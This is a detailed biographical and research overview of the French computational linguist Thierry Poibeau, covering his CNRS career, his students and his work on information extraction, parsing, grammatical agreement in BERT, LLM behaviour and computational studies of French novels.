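# Thierry Poibeau: career, research and writings of a French computational linguist

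## Training, posts and collaborators

Thierry Poibeau is a French computational linguist and a research director at the CNRS, France's national research organisation. He works at Lattice, a laboratory just outside Paris whose members study languages and texts, often using computers. He began in industry, spent six years in a computer science laboratory, and then moved to Lattice, which he later headed. His publications include work on programs that extract facts from text, studies of French novels and a general introduction to machine translation.

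Computational linguistics is the study of human language using computers. Its practical side, natural language processing (NLP), involves building and studying programs that analyse or produce language, such as those that translate, summarise, answer questions or pick out the names in a news story. When Poibeau started in the late 1990s, researchers still wrote much of the knowledge in these programs by hand, as dictionaries and grammar rules. Most of the field now works with language models, which are programs trained to predict missing or following words in text. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, are trained on very large text collections. Poibeau's career spans this change, and the subjects of his doctoral students follow it fairly closely.

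### From Thales to the CNRS

This outline of Poibeau's career comes from *Thierry Poibeau*, his page on the laboratory's website. From 1998 to 2002 he was a research engineer at Thales Recherche et Technologie, the research arm of the French defence and electronics group. His work there went into *Extraction automatique d'information* (2003), a book on information extraction, which turns free text into structured records. In the acknowledgements he thanks Célestin Sedogbo for letting him carry the research through at Thales, and Daniel Kayser and Adeline Nazarenko for guiding and supervising it. French researchers usually thank their doctoral supervisors in such terms, though Poibeau does not use the word "thesis" there.

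In 2002 he became an associate professor at the research centre for multilingual engineering (CRIM) of INALCO, a Paris institute that teaches languages from outside western Europe. In 2003 he joined the CNRS as a research fellow at LIPN, the computer science laboratory of the university then called Paris 13, where he stayed until 2009.

The CNRS employs its own researchers on permanent posts, and unlike university lecturers they have no duty to teach. The two main grades are *chargé de recherche*, which Poibeau translates as research fellow, and the more senior *directeur de recherche*, or research director. The English is misleading, because a research director need not direct anything. At the end of 2022 Lattice had one head, but Hcéres' *Rapport d'évaluation de l'unité Lattice* (2023), an assessment by the national agency that evaluates research units, counts five people at that grade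 or its equivalent.

Between the doctorate and the senior grade, researchers usually obtain the habilitation (*habilitation à diriger des recherches*, or HDR), which allows them to supervise doctoral students. Poibeau submitted his, *Des mots aux textes. Analyse sémantique pour l'accès à l'information* (2008), "From Words to Texts: Semantic Analysis for Information Access", at Paris 13. The work is labelled an HDR in *Thierry Poibeau*, his publication list in HAL, the French open repository for research. Three of the students he counts as his own had started by then, one in 2004 and two in 2006. A colleague who already held the habilitation would normally have taken formal responsibility for them.

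### Lattice: the grade and the headship

Lattice is a joint laboratory (*unité mixte de recherche*), the usual form of public research unit in France. The CNRS runs such units with one or more universities, and their staff have different employers. Lattice dates from January 2000, and its parent bodies are the CNRS, the École normale supérieure (ENS), which now belongs to the university PSL, and the Sorbonne Nouvelle. It occupies ENS premises in Montrouge. Of its 18 permanent researchers and lecturers at the end of 2022, the CNRS employed eight, the Sorbonne Nouvelle six, and two other universities and the ENS the other four.

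Poibeau moved to LATTICE between 2009, when he left LIPN, and 2012, when he became head. The move probably came early in that period, since the first students he lists at the Sorbonne Nouvelle and at the ENS began in 2010 and 2011. According to AERES's *LATTICE* (2013), a report by the agency that preceded Hcéres, the laboratory's general assembly voted for a new management in January 2012 and the parent bodies approved it early that year. Poibeau became head, with the linguist Sophie Prévost as his deputy, replacing Michel Charolles and Bernard Victorri, who had been in charge until the end of 2011. In RNSR's *LATTICE Langues, textes, traitements informatiques, cognition*, an entry in the national register of research units, Poibeau's term begins on 1 April 2012.

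He was a research director by 15 April 2013, the date of his reply to the evaluators, which lists him as both "Directeur de recherche au CNRS" and head of the laboratory.

Poibeau took over a small laboratory, Lattice, as several of its best-known linguists were retiring. The evaluators, who visited in December 2012, justified a new research group on corpora, modelling and automatic processing by the recent arrival of two senior NLP researchers. Isabelle Tellier led the group, which had the equivalent of about three full-time permanent staff. The evaluators gave Lattice their top mark for scientific output and organisation, and a B for its dealings with the wider society and economy. They also worried that the NLP work was spread over too many topics. They thought two of the new group's three themes, the construction of meaning and the modelling of language change, were still at a very early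 stage, and they advised Lattice to narrow its aims or recruit. Poibeau answered that the laboratory accepted some risk in opening new lines of work, and that any without tangible results would be stopped after a review halfway through the next five-year contract.

When Hcéres evaluated Lattice again in 2023, its committee did not repeat the complaint about dispersion. Ten of the 18 permanent researchers and lecturers had arrived since 2017. The committee said the laboratory's four lines of research met in the digital humanities, which use computational methods to study literature, history and other humanities subjects. It also counted around a hundred talks, broadcasts and other public activities since 2018. The management deserves some of the credit, but such a report cannot show how much of it is Poibeau's.

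By then he was no longer head. The French national library's authority record, *Thierry Poibeau*, lists him as director in 2018, and the national register still listed him as director when it was updated in March 2022, though such entries can be out of date. By the 2023 evaluation he and Prévost had exchanged places, with Prévost as head and Poibeau as her deputy. He still described himself as deputy head in July 2024. His grade stayed the same throughout, since research director is a CNRS rank and the headship was a role he held for some years.

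### Fellowships, chair and teaching

Alongside his CNRS post, Poibeau was a Rutherford Visiting Fellow in 2018–2019 at the Alan Turing Institute, the British national institute for data science and AI, dividing his time between London and Cambridge. He has also been an affiliated lecturer in theoretical and applied linguistics at the University of Cambridge, teaching computational and corpus linguistics, and a member of the university's digital humanities centre.

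Poibeau holds a chair at PRAIRIE, the Paris Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, since renamed PRAIRIE-PSAI. The chair is a research grant awarded to an individual, not a professorship. Hcéres lists it among the funding Lattice won from the French state's investment programme, and says it led to events and exchanges with companies on the digital humanities. Poibeau describes its subject more broadly, as NLP, digital humanities and the practical effects of AI on society.

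In Paris, Poibeau regularly teaches in PSL's master's degree in digital humanities, which the ENS runs with the École des chartes (a school for archivists and historians) and the École pratique des hautes études. He represents the ENS in the programme and lectures on NLP for humanities students. He also takes part in two intensive teaching weeks each year, one in spring on digital humanities and AI and one in autumn on AI and ethics.

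These posts and affiliations are not equally certain for 2026. The best documented of the outside affiliations is his membership of ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers. In May 2026 ELLIS's page *Thierry Poibeau* listed him as a member in natural language processing, employed by the CNRS. Cambridge Digital Humanities still had a profile of him online at the end of November 2026, describing him as a research director at Lattice and a member of PRAIRIE, but its wording had not changed since 2024 and it does not mention the lectureship. An undated author's note on AbeBooks, *Thierry Poibeau*, does mention the lectureship, but it is a bookseller's page and weak evidence for any particular year. The most recent source for the PRAIRIE chair and the PSL teaching is his own account of July 2024.

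### Doctoral students

Poibeau lists 19 doctoral students, 15 of whom had finished by mid-2024. The earliest three were at Paris 13 and worked on standard NLP subjects for the period. Amanda Bouffier (2004–2008) analysed the discourse structure of medical texts, Aurélien Bossard (2006–2010) worked on automatic summarisation, and Cédric Messiant (2006–2010) worked on collecting information about words from large bodies of text. The BnF record lists all three as Poibeau's collaborators. Bossard later became an associate professor at Paris 8. Poibeau says Bouffier became "an outstanding drummer" and an occasional consultant in text mining.

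The theses of the next few years stayed close to these. Mani Ezzat (2009–2013) extracted relations between entities, Zorana Ratkovic (2010–2014) studied parsing, the automatic analysis of sentence structure, as an aid to information extraction, and Pierre Marchal (2010–2015) compiled the patterns of complements that Japanese verbs take. Elisa Omodei's thesis (2011–2014) was the first to move away from these subjects, examining how the social ties and ideas of scientific communities changed together. Pablo Ruiz Fabo (2014–2017) then examined what NLP could offer the social sciences. From 2017, theses also covered literature, with Yuanfeng Lu working on the style of literary texts, Mylène Maignant on contemporary drama and, from 2022, Jean Barré on literary genres.

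The latest group of theses is about language models. Karim Lasri (2019–2023) studied how far BERT, a model Google released in 2018 that predicts masked words, generalises beyond its training examples. Noé Durandard, who started in 2023 in collaboration with the Technical University of Munich, works on opinions, tastes and cultural preferences in LLMs. Some older interests continued alongside the newer ones. KyungTae Lim, for example, wrote a thesis on multilingual parsing between 2017 and 2020, when the literary theses were already under way.

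Three of the theses had company funding under the Cifre scheme, in which a firm employs the student with a state subsidy and a laboratory supervises the research. Ezzat's was with Arisem. Miquel Cornudella Gaya (2014–2017) modelled the evolution of language with Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris. Tian Tian (2015–2019) worked with Synthesio, a company that monitors social media, on recognising names in texts with irregular spelling and grammar. Tellier began supervising Tian's thesis, and Poibeau is listed as supervisor after her death in June 2018. A fourth student, Messiant, had a grant from the DGA, the French defence procurement agency.

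Later funding has come from PRAIRIE, which paid for Lasri's thesis, and from Translitterae, a PSL graduate school in the humanities, which supported Maignant, Barré and Armin Pournaki. This fits the turn towards literature and the social sciences, where companies have less to gain from a thesis than from one on recognising names in text. Hcéres found that Lattice had had no Cifre theses in progress since 2019, and its committee strongly advised the laboratory to resume using the scheme, especially in the group Poibeau belongs to.

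### Collaborators

Poibeau and Anna Korhonen, a computational linguist at Cambridge, collaborated on research and jointly supervised Yufan Guo (2009–2013), who studied text zoning. Text zoning means labelling the parts of a scientific article by their function, such as giving background, describing a method or reporting a result. Poibeau's publications include a 2011 paper on doing this with weak supervision, which requires few hand-labelled examples.

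Korhonen also edited *Cognitive Aspects of Computational Language Acquisition* (2013) with Poibeau, Aline Villavicencio and Afra Alishahi. The book addresses the scientific question of whether a program that learns language from data can help explain how people learn it. Its opening chapter treats computational modelling as a method for studying human learners. Poibeau returned to the border between NLP and cognitive science in the introduction to another book, *Language, Cognition, and Computational Models* (2018). He names language acquisition and the history of linguistics among his main interests outside NLP, and his publications include historical papers on postwar French linguistics and on the reception of C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards's *The Meaning of Meaning*.

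With Lim and Niko Partanen, Poibeau worked on languages that have little annotated text. They built multilingual parsers and applied them to Finnish and two other Uralic languages, Saami and Komi. His interest in the Uralic family is linguistic as well as technical, and he lists language diversity and typology (the comparison of languages by their structure) among his research fields. He is also a partner in Medialex, a project on the relations between the media and politics. The sociologist Sylvain Parasie of Sciences Po leads the project, and the national audiovisual institute, INA, takes part.

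Frédérique Mélanie-Becquet works with Poibeau on literary research. In 2025 they wrote a paper with Barré and Newman Chen on character networks in French literature, which represent part of the plot through links between characters. That year's papers in *Thierry Poibeau*, his listing in the computer science bibliography dblp, show that he did much of his recent research with a small group. He and Antoine Bourgois worked on coreference in whole French novels, which involves tracing which names and pronouns refer to the same character, and joined Barré and Olga Seminck for a study of a literary archetype. In October 2025 he and Mingmeng Geng published a paper on whether anyone can reliably detect text written by an LLM, and what should count as such text.

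## Systems and experiments: extracting information, parsing and testing language models

Most of Poibeau's technical papers follow a plan common in NLP. He and his co-authors build a program or take an existing one, give it a defined task, and count how often it gets the right answer. In the early papers, they usually built the program themselves to make a useful tool. Recent papers more often test a language model released by someone else to learn how it behaves.

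### Extracting facts from text

In information extraction, someone decides beforehand which facts matter, such as which company has bought which, and the program fills in a form whenever a text reports one. It can ignore everything else. Earlier researchers had tried to build programs that understood whole texts. Poibeau calls this approach too ambitious in a chapter heading of *Extraction automatique d'information* (2003).

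Biologists had a clear use for such programs, because someone had to read the abstracts of published studies to find out which protein acts on which gene. A search of the Medline database for work on transcription (the copying of a gene into RNA) in one bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, returned 2,209 abstracts in 2002 and 2,693 about two years later. Poibeau addressed this task in a paper on extracting information from genomics databases with finite-state transducers, published in *Actes de la 8ème conférence sur le Traitement Automatique des Langues Naturelles* (2001), the proceedings of the main French NLP conference.

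A finite-state transducer is a pattern-matching machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a sentence word by word and moves to a new state whenever the next word fits one of its rules. As it moves, it writes output, such as a label for the word it has just read.

Take the statement that "the GerE protein inhibits transcription in vitro of the sigK gene". With a dictionary of names, a transducer can label GerE as a protein and sigK as a gene. A rule for the sequence protein, verb of control, "transcription of", gene then makes GerE the agent and the transcription of sigK the target, provided that the rule allows for the interrupting words "in vitro". The verb supplies the type of interaction, and the form is complete:

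| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type | negative (inhibition) |
| Agent | GerE protein |
| Target | transcription of the sigK gene |

*Event-based Information Extraction for the biomedical domain*, a 2004 paper that Poibeau co-wrote with Alphonse, Aubin and others, uses the same interaction as its example. (The form printed in the paper gives the type as "positive", evidently a slip, since the paper describes an inhibition.) Poibeau and his colleagues argue that real sentences of this kind also need a grammatical analysis, because the agent and the target are often far apart. Their project, Caderige, kept only sentences with at least two gene names, parsed them, and had a program learn the extraction rules from examples that biologists had marked. In a preliminary test on a chosen subset of sentences, 86% of the facts the rules extracted were correct (precision), and the rules found 69% of the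 facts in the texts (recall).

Extraction rules written for texts about genes don't work on texts about company takeovers, and writing new ones by hand is slow. *Generating extraction patterns from a large semantic network and an untagged corpus*, by Poibeau and Dutoit (2002), proposed a faster method. The user supplies a collection of raw text and an example phrase, such as *cession de société* ("transfer of a company"). The program then searches the text for phrases whose main words are close to those of the example in a semantic network, a database of 185,000 French word senses joined by more than a hundred types of link. Closeness depends on which ancestors two words share in the network and which they do not. Given *cession de société*, the program found *rachat d'activité* ("purchase of a business") and the verb *racheter* followed by a company name. A faulty link in the network also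 led it to propose *renoncer à se porter acquéreur* ("to give up buying"), so the user has to check the list. The program then uses 26 general templates to add grammatical variants of each accepted phrase, such as the passive.

They tried this on 300 French financial texts about takeovers, keeping 100 for testing. For the company being bought, six example phrases led to 25 new patterns that the user approved. Preparing the patterns took 10 hours, against 50 for a set written entirely by hand, but they performed worse. On a combined score for precision and recall, the handwritten patterns reached 81.9 for the company being bought and 70 for the buyer, while the semi-automatic ones reached 70.7 and 62. Human annotators scored about 95 on both. Some of the losses came from idioms missing from the network, such as *tomber dans l'escarcelle de* (roughly, "to fall into the purse of"), and others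 from sentences in which the buyer's name was too far from the verb.

Whether 40 hours are worth eight to eleven points depends on who is using the system. Poibeau and Dutoit point out that genomics databases are repetitive, so their users can tolerate a missed mention and mainly want correct records, while people monitoring a crisis want everything. The 2003 book takes this practical view throughout, describing Poibeau's extraction system, SEMTEX, and comparing the needs of four applications: technology watch, genomics, customer email and news agency wires. It also reports that his name-recognition program, built for journalism, did much worse on other kinds of text.

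### A lexicon of French verbs and doubts about gold standards

The takeover patterns describe how a few verbs and nouns behave in one kind of text. LexSchem, which grew out of Cédric Messiant's doctoral work at LIPN, does something similar for French verbs in general. It lists the constructions each verb takes. *Acheter* ("buy"), for example, can take an object alone, or an object followed by a phrase with *à*. Messiant and Poibeau (2008), in *LexSchem*, describe how they obtained this information without writing any of it by hand. (The published record adds Anna Korhonen as a third author.)

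Their program worked through ten years of the newspaper *Le Monde*, about 200 million words, which a parser had already analysed. In the sentence *La sécheresse s'abattit sur le Sahel en 1972-1973* ("The drought came down on the Sahel in 1972–1973"), the parser attaches two phrases to the verb, one with *sur* and one with *en*. Only the *sur* phrase belongs to the construction, because almost any verb can take a date. The program cannot make this distinction directly, so it relies on frequency. It calculates the share of a verb's occurrences that have a given construction, and rejects the construction if that share falls below a threshold. When a rare construction contains several prepositional phrases, the program drops the less common phrase and counts the sentence under the remaining construction. In the finished lexicon, *s'abattre sur* accounts for 420 occurrences, 88% of the verb's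 total.

The abstract gives 3,297 verbs and the body of the paper 3,268, counting a verb and its reflexive form separately. To measure quality, the authors compared 20 of them with a gold standard, a reference answer made by people, which they drew from a large French dictionary. Precision was 0.79 and recall 0.55. The usual way to combine the two is the F-measure, their harmonic mean:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.79 × 0.55 / (0.79 + 0.55) ≈ 0.65

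The harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two numbers, so a program cannot score well by listing only the few constructions it is sure of. Scores varied widely between verbs. Both were perfect for *s'abattre*. For *ouvrir* ("open"), every construction in LexSchem was right, but the lexicon had only 22% of those in the dictionary. The evaluation covered only twenty of the lexicon's more than 3,000 verbs, a small sample, because the dictionary was hard to turn into a usable reference.

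That difficulty led to a second paper at the same conference, *Do we still Need Gold Standards for Evaluation?*, in which Poibeau and Messiant object that a handmade reference differs in kind from the output of a statistical program. A program may produce graded scores, which the researcher must convert to yes-or-no decisions before comparing them with a dictionary. The reference is also always incomplete. If a newspaper uses a construction that the dictionary omits, the program's correct entry for it counts as an error. Even a good match with the reference does not show that the lexicon is useful.

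They do not propose abandoning gold standards. They distinguish intrinsic evaluation, which checks the output itself, from extrinsic evaluation, which checks whether the output improves another task, and find that the two correlate but give different information. Their point about partial references is supported by a later comparison of LexSchem with the *Lexique-Grammaire*, an older handmade lexicon. Messiant, Nakamura and Voyatzi (2009) found that the two lexicons contained different information and that each could be used to improve the other.

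### Parsing many languages, including small ones

LexSchem relied on a parser made for French. A decade later, Poibeau worked with KyungTae Lim on parsers for dozens of languages. A dependency parser links every word to its head, the word it depends on, and labels the link. In the sentence about the Sahel, *sécheresse* depends on the verb, with the label "subject".

Two scores are standard. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the percentage of words for which the parser finds the right head. The labelled attachment score (LAS) also requires the right label, so a parser that attached *sécheresse* to the verb but labelled it as the object would gain only on the UAS.

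Parsers learn from treebanks, collections of sentences that linguists have analysed by hand. English has large ones, but many languages have almost nothing, and word vectors can help in such cases. A neural parser represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which the word appears. Researchers can align the vectors of several languages so that words with similar meanings receive similar numbers. A parser trained on Finnish can then apply some of what it has learned about verbs of motion to a Komi verb with a similar vector, even if that verb never occurred in its training sentences. Lim, Partanen and Poibeau used North Saami and Komi-Zyrian as case studies in 2018. Partanen, Poibeau and others also described the first two Komi-Zyrian treebanks, which make it possible to measure a Komi parser's accuracy, in Universal Dependencies, an international collection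 that uses one annotation scheme for all its languages.

Sharing training data between languages does not always improve parsing. For the 2017 CoNLL shared task, a competition in which teams parse the same texts, Lim and Poibeau trained 69 models on single languages and 13 on several. The multilingual approach did better for 11 languages. Their system came fifth, with an average LAS of 70.93 over 81 test collections. A 2019 survey by Edoardo Maria Ponti, Poibeau, Korhonen and others also found that using databases of structural differences between languages had brought consistent but modest gains.

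For 2018, Lim, Poibeau and two other co-authors added ELMo, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each context. The new parser came fourth of 26 teams on LAS, with 73.02, and second on UAS, with 78.72. Its higher rank on UAS suggests that it was better at finding heads than at naming the relation. The rise of two points over 2017 is harder to interpret because the test sets had changed. The parser also came first in the event extraction part of a separate competition, which scored parsers by how much they helped another program. Poibeau had recommended this kind of extrinsic evaluation ten years earlier, and the task was close to his first subject.

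### Grammar in BERT

A parser learns grammar from sentences that people have analysed, but BERT handled much of English grammar correctly after learning only to fill in missing words. In 2022 Poibeau, his doctoral student Karim Lasri and the Pisa linguist Alessandro Lenci published several studies of how it did this. They used subject–verb agreement, the rule that gives "the boy laughs" but "the boys laugh". The experimenter hides the verb and checks whether BERT gives the correct form a higher probability than the wrong one. The task is harder when a noun of the other number, called an attractor, comes between the subject and the verb, as in "the boy that holds the keys goes".

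BERT might pass this test because it has learned the rule, or because it has often seen words like "boys" and "go" together. In *Does BERT really agree?*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) tried to separate these explanations using grammatical but meaningless sentences, such as "The passion that identifies the sellers binds". They created them by filling nine sentence structures with random words of the right category. Each set had 10,000 sentences, half singular and half plural, so guessing would score 50%.

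Without an attractor, BERT did nearly as well on nonsense as on meaningful sentences. With one, its accuracy on nonsense fell close to guessing, although it handled the same structures well in meaningful sentences. The researchers then replaced one word at a time in real sentences. Replacing the subject, which determines the verb's number, had little effect, but replacing words next to the verb lowered accuracy much more, even when those words belonged to a different clause. BERT also did better on sentences from Wikipedia, part of its training data, than on other meaningful sentences, which suggests some memorising. The researchers did not conclude that BERT had no grammar, since some linguists hold that human grammar is itself partly tied to particular words, and people might struggle with the same sentences.

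People also had trouble with nonsense sentences, though less than BERT did. In *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022) asked online participants to choose the better of two sentences that differed only in the verb. They used 540 items and kept the answers of 270 people. Nonsense lowered human accuracy in every structure except the simplest, and attractors generally made it worse. Across the nine structures, human scores accounted for 61% of the variation in BERT's scores on meaningful sentences and 65% on nonsense. These figures are fairly high, but they rest on nine averages, and BERT was tested on a larger set of the meaningful sentences than the participants were. BERT's accuracy generally fell more than people's when an attractor was present, but people had more trouble than BERT with some complicated sentences that had no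 attractor.

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens inside BERT, whereas the work above examines its answers. BERT passes each word through 12 layers, and each layer represents the word as a vector of 768 numbers. A simple classifier can usually tell from a noun's vector whether the noun is singular or plural, but that does not prove that BERT uses this information.

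So they removed it. A trained classifier has its own vector θ, the direction along which singular and plural differ. For a word vector r, the edited version is

r′ = r − (θ·r / ‖θ‖²) θ

which deletes whatever part of r lies along θ. They trained a new classifier on the edited vectors, deleted its direction as well, and continued until no classifier of this type could recover the number. Then they let BERT finish the sentence. The table gives the resulting loss of accuracy on agreement, in percentage points, by the layer at which they made the deletion.

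| Layer | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number deleted from the subject noun | 29 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number deleted at the hidden verb | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 |

Deleting the same number of random directions in these layers lowered accuracy by at most one point, so BERT relies on this information in particular. The table also shows that the information matters at the noun up to about layer 8, and afterwards at the verb. Directions learned from nouns had little effect at the verb's position, and those learned from verbs had little effect on nouns, so BERT encodes number separately for the two. Most of the information reaches the verb indirectly, through other words. Accuracy fell by about 10 points when the verb's position could not draw on the noun directly, but by up to 40 when no word in the sentence could.

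These results are now dated, since current LLMs are far larger than BERT and rarely make agreement errors in ordinary prose, but the finding about internal encoding has held up surprisingly well. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) split the internal vectors of Pythia-70M, a small model that predicts the next word, into thousands of separate features. They found some for plural nouns and others that lead the model to produce a plural verb. Removing these after a phrase such as "the men in the park" made the model choose a singular verb. The corresponding singular features had less effect, as if the model marked only the plural and treated the singular as the default. Two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, gave similar results. This is good evidence that models other than BERT also have usable number features.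 The experiments do not settle whether newer models still make agreement errors in nonsense sentences with attractors.

Agreement is a narrow test of understanding. Deleting a direction can show that a model depends on certain information when it picks a verb, but not that it connects the plural with there being more than one of something. Negation comes closer to meaning, and in 2024 Viola Gullace, Poibeau and three colleagues tested it on Italian BERT-type models. The models' predictions did not change when a sentence became negative, even where this produced a contradiction. This failure shows that the models did not capture part of the sentence's meaning. Success would have been less informative, because correct answers could still come from familiar word patterns.

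### How LLMs answer and rephrase

Chatbots also made it possible to compare humans and LLMs in conversation. Speakers tend to adapt to each other's word choice and style without noticing, and Noé Durandard, Saurabh Dhawan and Poibeau looked for this in LLMs in two 2025 papers. In one, they compared human and LLM answers to questions by turning the texts into vectors and measuring how close each answer was to its question. LLM answers were closer in meaning, while human answers were closer in style. Closeness in meaning is a measure of topic here, so an answer can be close to its question and still be wrong.

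Their other paper used language style matching, an established measure from psychology that compares how often two speakers use small function words such as pronouns and articles. LLMs scored below the human range or near the bottom of it. The researchers then adjusted the probabilities of candidate words during generation to favour those that would bring the model's style closer to its partner's. The scores rose substantially and the text stayed fluent. The technique is useful for chatbot designers, but the score is weak evidence of social understanding, since a mechanical adjustment to word choice can raise it.

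Poibeau's most recent work of this kind, *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), studies what happens when an LLM's output goes back in as input. A model rephrases a sentence, then rephrases the result, and so on for 50 rounds. In a variant, it translates the sentence into another language and back. The model receives only an instruction and the latest version each time, so the process is a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. The experiments started from the opening sentences of 450 documents, taken equally from books, film scripts and BBC news, and used four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B.

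If the model always picks the most probable word, the same input gives practically the same output every time, so the chain must loop once a sentence recurs. This usually happened within a few rounds. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue", while Llama alternated between a story that "commences" with a prologue and a narrative that "begins" with one. If the model instead samples among probable words, a repeated sentence does not necessarily lead to a loop, and the chains produced many more distinct versions.

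Mathematically, repeated paraphrasing can either reduce the diversity of texts, if many sentences lead to the same paraphrase, or increase it, if one sentence leads to many. Longer starting sentences tended to produce more versions, most clearly for GPT-4o-mini with sampling on the book texts (a correlation of 0.64). For Llama the link was weak and in one case negative. Some sentences still recurred when GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash alternated. Whole paragraphs rarely recurred word for word within 50 rounds, though single sentences inside them often did.

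## Studies of text collections: literature, politics and scientific writing

In 2020 Poibeau, his former doctoral student Pablo Ruiz Fabo and Barbara McGillivray argued that a difference in how results can be checked keeps NLP and the digital humanities apart. A parser's output can be compared with a reference answer, but a question about the history of the novel has none. For such a question, a high score shows only that a program processed the texts accurately enough, and a scholar still has to decide what the counts mean. NLP researchers have to show an improvement over earlier systems, which leads many of them to work on the same few collections. Humanities scholars each bring their own texts, which may be old or badly scanned, and often use off-the-shelf tools without checking how well they work.

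Scores can also be too harsh. In a standard competition on extracting key phrases, the best systems scored below 0.3 out of 1, because only exact matches with the human answers counted. Scholars still use such programs to get an overview of a collection, and approximate matches are good enough for that. The three authors wanted humanities researchers to help adapt NLP tools to their own texts, and wanted universities to give more credit for joint papers.

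### Finding characters in whole novels

Counting what a character does in a novel depends on coreference resolution, which means linking every "he" or "the captain", as well as the name, to the right character. Most coreference programs had been trained on extracts or short texts. In *The Elephant in the Coreference Room*, Bourgois and Poibeau (2025) annotated three complete French novels with 285,176 tokens (words and punctuation marks): Prévost's *Manon Lescaut*, George Sand's *Indiana* and Delly's *Dans les ruines*. A program marked the mentions of characters. An annotator then corrected them and decided whom each one referred to, which took about 40 hours per 100,000 tokens. In "Mrs. Smith and her husband", for example, "Mrs. Smith" and "her" share a label, the husband has another, and the couple have a third.

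Each novel has about 13,000 such mentions, so comparing every mention with all the earlier ones would involve about 87 million pairs. The program therefore compares a pronoun with only the previous 30 mentions, and a name or noun phrase with the previous 300. Thirty is enough for most pronouns, since 95% of them come within seven mentions of the last reference to the same person. But a character can disappear for several chapters, and for the most distant 1% of names and nouns the gap exceeds 1,700 mentions. To link mentions this far apart, the program applies its local decisions to the whole book. If it has consistently matched "Sir Ralph Brown" with "Raphael" where the two occur close together, it treats them as the same man everywhere. It also treats a phrase such as "Ralph and Mr. Delmare" as evidence that the two names refer to different people.

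The field's usual score is the average of three metrics. MUC counts correct links between mentions, B³ measures how much of each mention's group is right, and CEAF matches whole groups with characters.

| Text | Mentions marked by | MUC | B³ | CEAF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts of 2,000 tokens | people | 92.4 | 70.7 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Three full novels | people | 96.6 | 52.4 | 46.5 | 65.2 |
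| Three full novels | the program | 95.6 | 45.4 | 36.0 | 59.0 |

On the extracts, the program did better than the group's previous one, which had averaged 76.4. On whole novels, the average is much lower, although MUC is slightly higher. If the program wrongly joins two long chains, it makes only one bad link, so MUC hardly changes, but hundreds of mentions then belong to a mixture of two people.

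The output can still be useful. Bourgois and Poibeau tried to identify the gender of every character mention in a larger set of 31 texts that included the novels. Rules based on explicit clues, such as "Mrs", were almost always right but found only 37% of the male mentions and 47% of the female ones. When the program applied each clue to the whole coreference chain, it found more than 91% of each, and at least 90% of its answers were correct.

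### Detectives, serials and the canon

Barré, Seminck and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Construction of a Literary Archetype*, used a program of this kind to follow the detective through 150 years of French fiction, from Gaboriau's Lecoq to Fred Vargas's Adamsberg. Their collection, the *Chapitres* corpus, has nearly 3,000 works. They labelled 185 detectives in 156 novels, but only 47 were different characters, because Maigret and others recur. They also chose 419 other characters at random for comparison.

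For each character, the program collected the verbs with that character as subject, the adjectives and other descriptions, and the nouns after a possessive, as in "his overcoat". CamemBERT, a French language model similar to BERT, converted each word in its context into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the program represented the character by the average of these vectors. A classifier then learned to distinguish detectives from other characters. It correctly identified 91% of the detectives and 94% of the other characters, a balanced accuracy of 0.923. Simple word counts, used with the weaker of two classifiers, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.836.

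A classifier could do well by recognising particular characters, such as Maigret, so the researchers tested it on characters or authors they had entirely held out of training. Balanced accuracy stayed at about 0.90 for held-out characters and 0.91 for held-out authors, and at 0.89 when they held out whole fifty-year periods. These results are the study's best evidence that fictional detectives have had something in common throughout the period it covers.

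They then ran the classifier on the ten most frequently mentioned characters in each novel. It identified 713 detectives among 29,610 characters. The first appear around 1860, and their share rises to nearly 6% in the late 1930s, then falls to about 4%. Over time, detectives are also mentioned more often relative to the average character in the same book. Their typical verbs include "question", "discover" and "observe", and their typical possessions are overcoats, revolvers and watches. They are seldom described as loving, crying or having a mother.

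The rise depends partly on which novels the collection contains, and the figure of 713 is less certain than the test scores suggest. Detectives made up almost a third of the labelled characters but only 2.4% of those in the full run. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1% of the other characters as detectives, that would account for about 290 of the 713. The researchers also divide detectives into three phases: talkative early investigators; Maigret's generation, who sigh, smoke and drink; and rougher post-war figures who swear. The vocabulary fits what critics have written about the genre, but the researchers settled on three groups after looking at a plot of the data, so the number is partly their choice.

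In *Serialization and the Character-System*, Barré, Bourgois and Poibeau (2026) studied 12,011 French novels from 1800 to 1940 and found that detective novels concentrate less on one character than other novels of their period do. They linked characters who appeared in the same sentence, gave each a centrality score, and measured how unequal the scores were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all characters are equally central and close to 1 if one dominates. Detective novels scored 0.043 lower. An investigation gives suspects and witnesses plenty to do, even if the detective is mentioned most.

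The average Gini coefficient over all novels fell to 0.407 in 1855–1875 and rose to 0.451 in 1920–1940. Authors who wrote mainly for newspaper serials averaged 0.392, against 0.441 for a literary comparison group. To test whether such small differences were reliable, the researchers compared the program's results with the hand-annotated novels. In *Dans les ruines*, the program found 190 characters where the annotator had found 59, yet its Gini coefficient was only 0.014 too low. In *Indiana*, it counted the protagonist as several characters and gave a coefficient of 0.537 instead of 0.617.

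The error for *Indiana* is nearly twice the historical rise. Errors that are more common in one kind of novel do not cancel out over thousands of books, as random errors largely do. The program is likely to split characters who go by several names, as the disguised heroes of serial novels often do. Barré and colleagues acknowledge this risk and consider their twelve test novels too few to rule it out. They also had no record of how each book first appeared and classified authors instead, so the comparison cannot show that serial publication caused the difference.

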